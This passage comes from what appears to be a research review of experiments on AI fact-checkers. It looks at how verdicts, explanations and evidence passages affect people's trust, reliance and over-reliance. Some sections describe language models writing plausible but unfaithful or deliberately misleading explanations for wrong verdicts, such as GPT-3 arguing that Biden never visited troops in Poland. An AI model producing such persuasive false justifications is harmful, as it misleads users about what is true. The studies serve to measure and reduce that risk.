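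The 2024 paper concludes that written explanations improved the crowdworkers' performance, but its reported tests compare crowdworkers with journalists within each group, not crowdworkers with and without explanations. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers in the group with highlights (p = 0.02). The difference narrowly missed significance in the group with the score alone (p = 0.06), and journalists had no clear advantage in the group with written explanations (p = 0.32). Each group had only eight to ten journalists, so the last result is weak evidence that crowdworkers with written explanations were as accurate as journalists.

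In the 2025 paper, Schmitt and colleagues conclude more cautiously that explanations do not consistently improve performance. They report a higher median accuracy with written explanations but also a wider spread.

Both papers also warn that explanations can lead to over-reliance. Crowdworkers, who were non-experts, did over-rely on the system, following the two wrong scores much more often than journalists did. But the published figures combine the three versions of the system, so they do not show whether explanations made this worse. The 2025 paper adds that explanations can lead to overconfidence, though its reported results include no measure of confidence. Its firmest finding is that people can find explanations useful without clearly performing better.

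### The same information in different formats

Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking*, compared five kinds of explanation with a verdict-only condition. They showed 180 people, 30 in each condition, 12 political news headlines labelled true or false by an automated fact-checker. Three of the explanations showed how much each word in the headline had supposedly contributed to the verdict. These imitated displays of attention weights, which some language models place on different words, and of the results of LIME and SHAP, two common methods for estimating the influence of each part of an input. Of the other two, one showed social media comments about the story and the other showed excerpts from other news articles.

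Only the SHAP display clearly raised agreement with the fact-checker, from 3.24 to 3.49 on a 1-to-4 scale. Agreement was 3.21 with the attention display, although Lim and Perrault had designed it to contain the same word scores. SHAP used colours and arrows to show whether a word counted for or against the headline, while the attention display used a single colour. So presentation affected how persuasive the explanation was, even though the information was much the same.

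People's judgments also varied less with the LIME and SHAP displays than with the verdict alone. Lim and Perrault take this as a sign that people relied on the explanations. Another possibility is that scores close to the top of the scale had less room to vary. None of the explanations changed how willing people were to share the headlines.

The experiment cannot show whether any of this was good. Lim and Perrault measured agreement with the fact-checker by comparing people's answers with the truth, which works only if all its verdicts were correct. In the terms used here, they measured something close to *a* and did not measure *b*. The SHAP display might have been just as persuasive with wrong verdicts.

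Compared with the verdict alone, news excerpts raised average agreement on true headlines but lowered it on false ones. Lim and Perrault wonder whether distrust of the media made people doubt excerpts that contradicted a headline. If so, evidence helps only readers who accept its source. When Schmitt and colleagues asked the crowdworkers in their experiment how they decide whether an article is reliable, about 69% of the answers mentioned the source's reputation or credibility. Highlighting words in a headline does not help readers judge the source.

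Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, varied both the explanation and the supposed author of the fact-check. They randomly assigned 291 American adults to six conditions, in which either an AI system or human fact-checkers flagged social media posts. The flag came with contradicting evidence, a note about suspicious wording, or no explanation. People preferred some explanation to none and trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally, according to Penn State's account of the study, *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*.

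That equality hid two beliefs with opposite effects on trust. People tended to trust an AI fact-checker more if they thought of machines as objective and precise, and less if they thought machines lack human judgment. Participants understood the contradicting evidence better than the notes on wording, but it was also more likely to remind them that a machine lacks human judgment, apparently because they regard weighing evidence as a job for people.

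Penn State quotes Liao as saying that explanations may help people calibrate their trust. The published results cover trust and understanding but do not compare people's reliance on correct and incorrect flags, so this possibility remains untested.

### What a wrong or unsure fact-check does to belief

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) measured the harm that a poor automated fact-check can do. They showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some saw a fact-check from ChatGPT 3.5 below each headline, some could choose to reveal it, some saw fact-checks written by people, and the rest saw only the headlines. Everyone who saw ChatGPT's verdict saw its full text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of any reasons given with it.

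ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain verdicts on the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling three as true and four as false and giving uncertain verdicts on the other 13. This model is now far out of date, but its mistakes make the experiment useful.

When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points compared with people who saw no fact-check. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points. Both results come from exploratory analyses, and the second rests on only two headlines, but they suggest that readers do not treat "not enough evidence" as neutral. When unsure, ChatGPT often began by saying that the claim was possible, which some readers may have taken as mild support. Researchers have since tested explanations that deliberately describe a system's uncertainty,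 as in *Show me the evidence* (2026).

Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones. Human-written fact-checks improved this by 18 points, nearly all of it from greater belief in true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, so it could do little to produce the same benefit. Its high accuracy on false headlines helped little because fact-checks of false headlines seem to have had little effect, whoever wrote them.

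The fact-checks also made people more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed (by 11 points) and false headlines that it was unsure about (by 10 points). Lim and Perrault found no effect on sharing, but they tested only what an explanation adds to a verdict. When people decide what to share, they may respond to the verdict and pay little attention to the explanation.

### Why the results differ

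These experiments did not all measure the same thing:

| Experiment | Wrong verdicts | Verdict-only condition | Evidence on whether explanations change *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Half | Yes | Direct |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Two of eight | Yes | None published for each version separately |
| Lim and Perrault | None | Yes | None |
| Liao and colleagues | Not compared with right ones | Yes | None, because the main outcome was trust |
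| DeVerna and colleagues | Four of 40, with 15 more unsure | No | None, because explanations did not vary |

This explains some of the apparent disagreement. An explanation that raised both *a* and *b* would look beneficial in Lim and Perrault's experiment, where the verdicts were always right. It would probably also look beneficial in Schmitt and colleagues' accuracy figures, since three quarters of the scores were right. Kim and colleagues' experiment would show both increases.

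How much people already knew probably matters too. Kim and colleagues chose obscure facts and asked people not to look them up, so participants had little to check a fluent paragraph against. Lim and Perrault's participants already agreed strongly with the verdicts before any explanation, and some recognised the news stories, which left less room for an explanation to increase agreement. The journalists in Schmitt and colleagues' experiment were so accurate unaided that the system barely changed their performance. If so, explanations most affect the people least able to judge them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

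The effect of format is harder to separate from the other differences between the studies. Kim and colleagues tested fluent paragraphs that gave reasons for the answer. Most of Lim and Perrault's explanations were graphics about individual words, which give readers no argument to follow and little information about whether the claim is true, so it is not surprising that the paragraphs had a clearer effect. But Lim and Perrault had only 30 people in each condition, and even the SHAP result was close to the smallest difference they could have detected. Their other explanations may have had real effects that the experiment was too small to find.

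### How the experimenters made the explanations

None of these studies tested whether an explanation was faithful. In three of them, the explanations could not have been faithful because there was no automated process behind the verdicts for them to report. Kim and colleagues decided whether Theta would be right or wrong on each question, then asked ChatGPT why the chosen answer was correct. Schmitt and colleagues added the highlights by hand and used explanations written by people, and Lim and Perrault drew mock-ups.

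Explanations can therefore increase both trust and reliance without being faithful at all. These experiments don't show whether faithful explanations would have had a different effect, because participants never saw any. The over-reliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment also can't be attributed to unfaithfulness, since the explanations for right and wrong answers were equally unfaithful.

Kim and colleagues defined an explanation as support for the answer, without assuming that it described how the model had reached that answer. In their think-aloud study, however, nine of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's responses to be at least partly an account of how it had arrived at its answers, especially when the responses cited sources or set out steps. One of them took a citation to imply "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source." Three other participants firmly rejected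 the idea that the responses described ChatGPT's process. In the online experiment, the researchers analysed 200 follow-up questions, of which 17.5% requested sources and only 3.5% asked how Theta had reached its answer.

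## Experiments that compare explanations with the evidence itself

A fact-checker could show users the relevant documents it has found instead of explaining its verdict. Documents take longer to read than an explanation, but they let people judge a claim without depending on the system's reasoning.

### ChatGPT's explanations and Wikipedia passages

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023; final version 2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of explanations with the evidence itself, using GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, and checking each one required at least two separate Wikipedia sentences.

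The participants formed five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had ranked most relevant, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on the same paragraphs. The fourth saw two arguments by ChatGPT, one that the claim was true and one that it was false, with no overall verdict. The last saw the paragraphs together with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation.

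ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims. The table shows people's accuracy separately for the claims ChatGPT got right and those it got wrong, even for the groups that never saw its verdict. Anyone who misjudged a claim that ChatGPT also misjudged in effect agreed with it, so readers can calculate the acceptance gap from the other two columns.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Gap |
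|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.10 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.33 |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.22 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.29 |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.30 |

Overall, people judged 74% of claims correctly with ChatGPT's explanations, 73% with the passages and 59% with neither. They took about 1.0 minute per claim with the explanations and 2.5 minutes with the passages. But on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than chance.

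The explanation group still had a larger gap than people with no help, so ChatGPT did not simply make them more accepting. The group given passages had an even larger gap. But with 16 people in each group, both differences are uncertain. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts the improvement from no help to explanations between −0.07 and 0.31.

Si and colleagues describe their result as over-reliance on explanations, but they never showed participants ChatGPT's verdict without its explanation, so they cannot rule out over-reliance on the verdict. When ChatGPT was wrong, participants' accuracy fell from 49% with no help to 35% with the verdict and explanation. The verdict alone might have caused most of that drop, since in Kim and colleagues' experiment the bare answer affected people more than the explanation did.

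They also did not test whether the explanations were faithful. In the examples they print, ChatGPT gives its verdict in the first sentence and its reasons afterwards. The written reasons therefore cannot have produced the verdict, though they might still correctly describe what did.

### How people caught the mistakes

Participants wrote down how they had reached each decision. When participants who had only the explanation correctly rejected a wrong verdict, their most common reason was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then wrote that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

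People who accepted wrong verdicts often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and so trusted ChatGPT. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Within the explanation group, slower participants tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.54, though among only 16 people).

People who had both the passages and ChatGPT's verdict relied on the passages in 63.5% of the cases where they correctly rejected a wrong verdict, and on a contradiction in 15.9%. They spent slightly longer per claim (2.7 minutes) than people who had only the passages, but they were right on fewer of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong (43% compared with 54%). The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that a wrong verdict can still mislead people who have read the evidence.

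People in the explanation group also rejected some correct verdicts, usually because they relied on their own knowledge or guessed. One participant believed a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because they thought they remembered hearing about it on a tour.

### Arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues hoped that seeing arguments for and against a claim would make people think harder. Compared with a single explanation, seeing both arguments raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the verdict was right. Both changes were statistically significant. Part of the reason must be that participants who saw both arguments had no verdict to follow.

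In 41.8% of cases, people chose the side that seemed stronger. This works only if the true side is easier to argue for, and sometimes it wasn't. One false claim was that Joe Torre's 2,326 wins ranked third among baseball managers. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated that rank, and its argument against the claim gave the correct one, fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, so a reader without the passages could not tell which rank was invented.

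In another 26.9% of cases, both arguments gave the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the side it was assigned. That was a useful clue, but it depended on the model's weakness. A model that can argue well for anything would not give it away. (Later experiments have tested two-sided explanations of newer models' answers.)

The two arguments were no better than the passages. ChatGPT wrote each one after being told which side to argue, so they were not explanations of a verdict in the usual sense. At most one could match whatever would have led ChatGPT to its own verdict, and readers could not tell which.

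### How accurate a system must be for explanations to win

The comparison between explanations and passages depends on how often the system is right. Suppose that people react as they did in this experiment, and let *p* again be the share of verdicts that are right. Explanations then give higher average accuracy than passages when

0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) > 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*)

This simplifies to 0.08*p* > 0.19(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.70. Explanations add eight points when the verdict is right and subtract 19 when it is wrong, so right verdicts must outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one for a net gain.

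| System right | Accuracy with explanations | Accuracy with passages | Wrong verdicts accepted per 1,000 claims, with explanations | Same, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 67% | 325 | 230 |
| 70% | 71% | 72% | 195 | 138 |
| 78% | 76% | 74% | 143 | 101 |
| 90% | 82% | 77% | 65 | 46 |
| 95% | 84% | 78% | 33 | 23 |

Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5, and a fact-checker built on one would almost certainly be right on more than 70% of claims like these. If these figures held, its users would judge claims more accurately on average with explanations than with passages, and in less than half the time. But they would accept 65% of the fact-checker's mistakes, while people reading the passages would misjudge only 46% of the same claims.

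As before, blind acceptance scores well on average accuracy. With a system that is right 95% of the time, someone who accepted every verdict without reading the explanations would score about 11 points higher than the average person who read them.

The comparison with passages also changes if some mistakes do more harm than others. If accepting a wrong verdict does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even point becomes 19*k* / (19*k* + 8), which is 92% when *k* is 5 and 96% when *k* is 10. For a claim about a drug dose, the passages might be the better choice even with a system that is right 90% of the time.

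The whole calculation assumes that people would treat a better system's verdicts as they treated ChatGPT's in 2023, and there are several reasons to doubt this:

- A better model probably contradicts itself less. If the people who caught mistakes through contradictions had accepted those verdicts instead, accuracy on wrong verdicts would have been about 21%, and the break-even point would be 81%.
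- People who know that a system is usually right may accept more of everything it tells them, including its mistakes.
- The claims that a good system still gets wrong may be the ones where the documents are misleading or incomplete. People reading the passages would then do worse on them too, which would lower the break-even point.
- Search has its own failures. The ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims, and people with passages were less accurate on the rest. Better search would help them as well as the system.

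The 70% break-even point is also imprecise, because the eight-point advantage on right verdicts was not clearly different from zero. If the true advantage were four points, the break-even point would be 83%. A break-even point probably exists, but its value is uncertain.

### Passages and explanations with a newer model

A more recent experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, avoids one of the problems in Si and colleagues' design. Participants checked details that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the system's answers were wrong. Every participant saw these answers, along with either the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model.

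People given the three paragraphs were about as accurate as those given the full article, and faster. People given explanations were fast too, but they accepted more of the system's answers and caught fewer of its mistakes. There were signs that this problem was worse for complex answers.

Because every group saw the answers, the answers alone cannot account for the difference between groups. The explanations may have persuaded people, or the participants who saw them may have had too little to check the answers against, since they had no source text. Some of the explanations for wrong answers included a statement that the answer was wrong, and Irons and colleagues left these in. That should have made mistakes easier to catch, so the average may understate how misleading the other explanations were.

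The explanations for wrong answers could not have been faithful, because the researchers told the model to invent plausible but incorrect answers, then asked it in a separate prompt to justify them from the article.

The shortness of explanations is probably not their main problem. Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, gave 100 people full web pages about political statements and another 100 people a language model's summaries of the same pages. Neither group saw a verdict. On a six-level scale, both groups chose the same rating as professional fact-checkers 31% of the time, and the group with summaries was faster. With accuracy this low, the test might have missed some harm from the summaries, but it suggests that a model can condense evidence without the harm that Irons and colleagues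 found when a model generated arguments for an answer.

### Evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Greta Warren and colleagues tested with 208 people whether an explanation adds anything when a fact-checker also shows its evidence. Each person saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, with verdicts by Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights. The researchers chose the claims so that half the verdicts were wrong.

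All participants saw the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage, and could click to open two short pieces of evidence. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. The third group saw no explanation, which makes it a true verdict-only condition.

| Group | Used right verdicts (*a*) | Used wrong verdicts (*b*) | Gap | Opened all the evidence |
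|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.37 | 57% |
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% | 0.39 | 55% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.37 | 83% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts, and the gaps were nearly identical. They did not change trust ratings either. People rated the verdict explanations somewhat more useful than no explanation, and said they relied most on the evidence.

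The certainty percentage had a clearer effect. People used 63% of verdicts when the model's certainty was high and 47% when it was low. The researchers had paired high certainty with wrong verdicts as often as with right ones, so it could not help people tell them apart.

Explanations reduced how much evidence people opened. Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account predicts this, since an explanation that quotes the evidence saves people the trouble of reading it. Reading less evidence seems to have done little harm in this experiment, but it would do more if an explanation left out the passage that mattered.

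For example, the model wrongly judged it true that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, even though its evidence included the words "Yes, but not all tea bags". The uncertainty explanation quoted these words as a reason for doubt, while the verdict explanation omitted them and quoted a nearby sentence about the "vast majority of brands". Differences like this may be why people used wrong verdicts least often when they saw uncertainty explanations, although that result could be due to chance. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations confusing.

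The explanations also looked like reports of the model's process. Each began by listing "the parts of the evidence with the most impact" on the verdict or on the model's certainty. The researchers standardised that opening and lightly edited the text, but did not test whether the quoted parts really had the most impact on the verdict. Participants still used the explanations to judge the system, and one wrote of being able to "spot errors in the AI's logic".

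*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that discusses the same experiment, adds that people often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. This finding comes from participants' written comments, so it shows that some people did this but not how often they succeeded.

### Why Warren and colleagues found less over-reliance

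Warren and colleagues present their result as more optimistic than earlier ones. People in their experiment used only about a third of the AI's wrong verdicts, whereas Si and colleagues' participants accepted about two thirds. Much of this difference comes from what the studies asked participants. Si and colleagues asked whether each claim was true or false, so anyone who rejected a verdict had to commit to the opposite one. Warren and colleagues let people choose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research", so anyone who was unsure could choose the second option without judging the claim. People also chose it for about 27% of the correct verdicts.

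In a pilot study with five people, the researchers asked whether claims were true or false and set no time limit. The participants concentrated on the evidence and largely ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the question and added a limit of five minutes per claim to get people to pay attention to the system. The pilot was very small, but it suggests that people may not need an explanation when the evidence is short and close at hand.

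Warren and colleagues' evidence was also unusually easy to use. They gave participants two excerpts and told them to assume that both were reasonably reliable, whereas Si and colleagues gave theirs ten paragraphs of about 190 words each, with only the first open at the start. For at least three of the four wrong verdicts, an excerpt plainly contradicted the verdict. For example, the model rejected a claim that Lagan Valley is among the least wooded areas of Northern Ireland, although one excerpt called the claim fair. Real users have to judge for themselves whether a source is reliable, and several participants complained that they could not see where the evidence came from.

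With these differences set aside, the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The closest comparison in Si and colleagues' data is between people who had only the passages and people who also had the verdict and explanation. Adding them raised agreement with ChatGPT by eight points when it was right and 11 when it was wrong. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, everyone already had the verdict, and adding the explanation raised acceptance by only three and four points. This difference would make sense if most of the influence came from the verdict.

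The newer experiment also cannot rule out a moderate effect of explanations. If all responses are treated as independent, its results are compatible with anything from a 4-point fall to a 12-point rise in acceptance of wrong verdicts. That range includes both of Kim and colleagues' estimates, which were rises of about five points without sources and nine with them.

Warren and colleagues give good reason to think that people will read evidence when it is short and one click away. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where participants had to follow links to other websites, only about 26% read it. There is less reason to think that explanations are harmless once people have read the evidence.

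### Splitting a claim into steps

Another way to make evidence easier to use is to split a claim into parts that people can check one at a time. For example, a claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services could be split into the claims that it is a treaty, that it was created to extend the trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it.

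*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people. The fact-checker used GPT-3.5 to split each claim into steps and an older model, Flan-T5, to answer each step from Wikipedia passages. A program then combined the answers into a verdict. Each person used the retrieved passages to judge ten claims, then saw the system's verdict on each and could change their answer. The verdict was right on seven of the ten claims.

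One group saw only the verdict at the second stage, and another also saw the system's steps and its answer to each. A third group worked through the steps themselves before seeing the system's answers. The last group did the same and also had to rate how useful each passage was. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the published accuracy on each claim.

| Group | *a* | *b* | Gap | Accuracy |
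|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 86% | 66% | 0.20 | 71% |
| Saw the system's steps | 86% | 76% | 0.10 | 67% |
| Worked through the steps | 80% | 66% | 0.14 | 66% |
| Worked through the steps and rated passages | 74% | 68% | 0.07 | 62% |

Seeing the system's steps made people accept more wrong verdicts but did not increase how many correct ones they accepted. A stricter measure showed a similar effect, using only cases where people first judged a claim correctly and then saw a wrong verdict. They kept their correct answer 73% of the time when they saw only the verdict, but only 47% of the time when they also saw the steps, a statistically significant difference.

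This result matters because the steps were faithful in an important respect. The program computed the verdict from the displayed answers, so people saw what had led to it, though not why Flan-T5 had answered each step as it did. Every wrong verdict came with at least one wrong answer that people could have found. But a wrong answer to a small question looks much like a right one, and the display may have made the verdict seem more carefully reasoned. The experiment included only three wrong verdicts, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is a clear reason not to assume that faithful explanations prevent over-reliance.

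Working through the steps brought *b* back down to the level of the verdict-only group, but it also lowered *a*. He and colleagues conclude that the method reduces over-reliance in some cases and causes under-reliance in others. Rating the passages made things worse, and people in that group found the task more mentally demanding. All of these participants and the verdict-only group had to judge the claim before seeing the verdict, so even the simplest version made people look at the evidence first.

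People who judged the individual steps more accurately also did better overall (70% compared with 58%). He and colleagues take this as support for the method when people engage with it properly. It could also mean that careful people do better at both.

The results varied widely from claim to claim. On a claim about a species of moth, 26% of people who worked through the steps rejected the wrong verdict, compared with 9% of those who saw only the verdict. On a claim about the company behind the Orient Express, working through the steps reduced the share who rejected the wrong verdict from 33% to under 15%. The steps could also lower acceptance of a correct verdict. On a claim about Adrian Haynes, a Wampanoag chief, the passages did not contain enough to confirm one detail about his naval service. Acceptance of the correct verdict was 80% with the verdict alone, 63% when people saw the steps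 and 50% when they worked through them.

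## Experiments with empty and deliberately misleading explanations

Most of the experiments so far used explanations written by a language model, without controlling their quality. Other researchers have set the quality in advance, using either arguments for a verdict they know is wrong or reasons that contain no information.

### Reasons that carry no information

Psychologists studied empty reasons long before automated fact-checkers existed. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to use it first. They gave some people no reason, others a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and the rest an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter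 had more.

| Request | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% | 24% |
| Empty reason | 93% | 24% |
| Real reason | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people agreed out of habit to small requests that came with a reason, without noticing what the reason was.

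Later writers often leave out that condition and cite the experiment as proof that any reason will do. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) collects examples and points out that the data are noisy. Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people, so the 33-point advantage of the empty reason over no reason has a standard error of 14 points. The evidence that the effect depends on the size of the favour is weaker still, with a difference of 33 points and a standard error of 19.

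Valerie Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result. Participants agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. This claim is much weaker than the popular one, but it fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, in which people examine a reason when enough depends on it.

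### Empty explanations from computers

Langer and colleagues called a reason with no content, such as "because I have to make copies," "placebic," by analogy with a placebo. A fact-checker's equivalent might be "This claim is false because the evidence does not support it." In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues had thirty people try a prototype that recommended food with real explanations, empty ones or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. But with only about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, and it measured trust, not reliance.

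Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger experiment that measured what people learned as well as how they felt. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming their state pension. In a practice round of ten cases, everyone saw the best answer after each choice. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw an empty explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", and a third saw an informative one, such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later". Everyone then took a test without explanations.

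People who had seen informative explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those who had seen empty ones and 2.9 for those who had seen none. The difference between the informative and empty groups was significant (p = 0.003), but their satisfaction with the AI system that gave the explanations differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale. The informative explanations accurately reflected the calculator behind the answers, so faithful explanations taught people something that did not show up in their satisfaction ratings.

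People who saw empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice round than people who saw no explanations, which surprised Shymanski and colleagues. The earlier results they review are mixed. Bingjie Liu found that empty explanations increased trust if people thought a human had made the decision, but not if they thought a machine had. Pias and colleagues found that empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier.

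Poor explanations can also make people trust a system less. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people doing an image-recognition task underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), participants guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI system. Those who saw plausible explanations that did not reflect how the system worked were less likely to follow it than those who saw no explanation. Participants mostly went with their own intuition. An explanation gives people something to disagree with, which may matter more when they already have an opinion about the song.

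### Good and bad reasons for health advice

Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) brought this question to fact-checking in *Right, No Matter Why*. They asked 300 Americans to rate ten statements about health from −10 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct). Participants then saw advice from a supposed AI fact-checker and rated each statement again. The advice was wrong on five statements.

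One group saw only a verdict. A second group also saw a plausible explanation by ChatGPT, which had written arguments for both sides of every statement so the researchers could show whichever they needed. The third group saw a poor explanation, which was vague, off topic or better suited to the opposite verdict.

The table averages the published results across statements. The last column is calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

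| Advice | Moved towards wrong advice | Moved towards right advice | Changed sides after wrong advice | Changed sides after right advice | Average movement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 55% | 60% | 26% | 23% | 2.7 |
| Poor explanation | 59% | 61% | 25% | 25% | 2.8 |
| Plausible explanation | 72% | 66% | 37% | 34% | 4.6 |

More than half of the ratings moved towards a verdict given without an explanation, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Some of this movement may not reflect reliance on the verdict, because even small shifts counted and no group rated the statements twice without advice. But people clearly did not need an explanation to take the advice seriously.

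Sergeeva and colleagues conclude that receiving advice at all often matters more than the kind of explanation. This is true of how many people shifted their judgments, but plausible explanations also made people shift further, adding nearly three quarters as much movement as the verdict alone had produced.

It is less clear whether plausible explanations helped wrong advice more than right advice. With them, the share of people who moved rose by 17 points for wrong advice and 6 points for right advice, but the share who changed sides rose by 11 points for both. The wrong and right advice also concerned different statements, which may account for part of any difference.

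The effect on majority opinion was easier to see. For three of the five statements, most people were right before they saw the wrong advice. A verdict with no explanation left all three majorities in place, poor explanations overturned one, and plausible explanations overturned all three.

### Why some poor explanations still worked

On average, poor explanations added almost nothing to the verdict's effect, but the results differed between two kinds of text. Three explanations were plainly off topic. One discussed soda to defend taking a shower to sober up, another discussed the effects of pink salt on cats, and a third recommended cucumber to justify sweets for diabetics. On these statements, about 52% of people who saw the explanations moved towards the advice, compared with 57% of those who saw only the verdict.

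Two other "poor" explanations cited research in support of false statements. One mentioned recent research on coughing during a heart attack, and the other described a conference presentation linking sugary drinks to type 1 diabetes. On these statements, 74% moved towards the advice, compared with 62% for the verdict alone. This comparison involves only five statements, chosen after the results were known, so it is only suggestive. But it does not look like the copying-machine result, in which any reason was enough. People seem to have noticed when a reason was irrelevant and been impressed by a study they could not check.

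Noticing a poor explanation did not make people reject its verdict. In the group with poor explanations, 29% complained that the explanations did not match the statements, yet participants in the group overall shifted their judgments about as much as those who saw only verdicts. They may have ignored the explanations and accepted the verdicts. In the group with plausible explanations, only one person found fault with any of them, although half of the explanations supported wrong advice.

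### Arguments for the wrong verdict

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on misleading explanations. In the experiment, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise their rating. The feedback was only a verdict for 289 people and included an explanation for the other 300. Half of the feedback was wrong.

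The explanations came from GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. The researchers gave it a headline followed by "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", and it completed the sentence. For the true headline that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland, for example, the misleading explanation was that he had never visited troops there. The researchers generated five explanations with each prompt for each of 40 headlines. They used software to select relevant texts with little repetition, and checked the facts and logic themselves. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one misleading explanation. Participants therefore saw better texts than GPT-3 usually produced, although current models would write more convincing ones without this selection and checking.

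The averages below are calculated from the published regression.

| Headline | Verdict | Final rating with verdict only | Final rating with explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Right | 3.62 | 3.77 | +0.15 |
| True | Wrong | 2.61 | 2.36 | −0.25 |
| False | Right | 1.68 | 1.61 | −0.07 |
| False | Wrong | 2.39 | 2.64 | +0.25 |

Every explanation pushed people towards the verdict it came with. When a wrong verdict had no explanation, people still rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones. When it had a misleading explanation, they rated the false headlines higher.

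Danry and colleagues' own figures look larger. They report that wrong verdicts alone changed belief by 0.71 for false headlines and −1.72 for true ones, and that misleading explanations changed it by a further 0.32 and −0.72. But the figures for true headlines are interaction terms, which must be added to the figures for false headlines to give the actual effect. Wrong verdicts alone therefore lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01 (0.71 − 1.72), and misleading explanations lowered it by a further 0.40 (0.32 − 0.72).

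These figures also compare wrong feedback with right feedback, not with what people believed beforehand. The 0.32 for false headlines is the sum of the 0.25 by which misleading explanations raised belief and the 0.07 by which honest ones lowered it. For true headlines, misleading explanations lowered belief by 0.25 and honest ones raised it by 0.15, which gives the 0.40. Misleading explanations did change belief in this experiment, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

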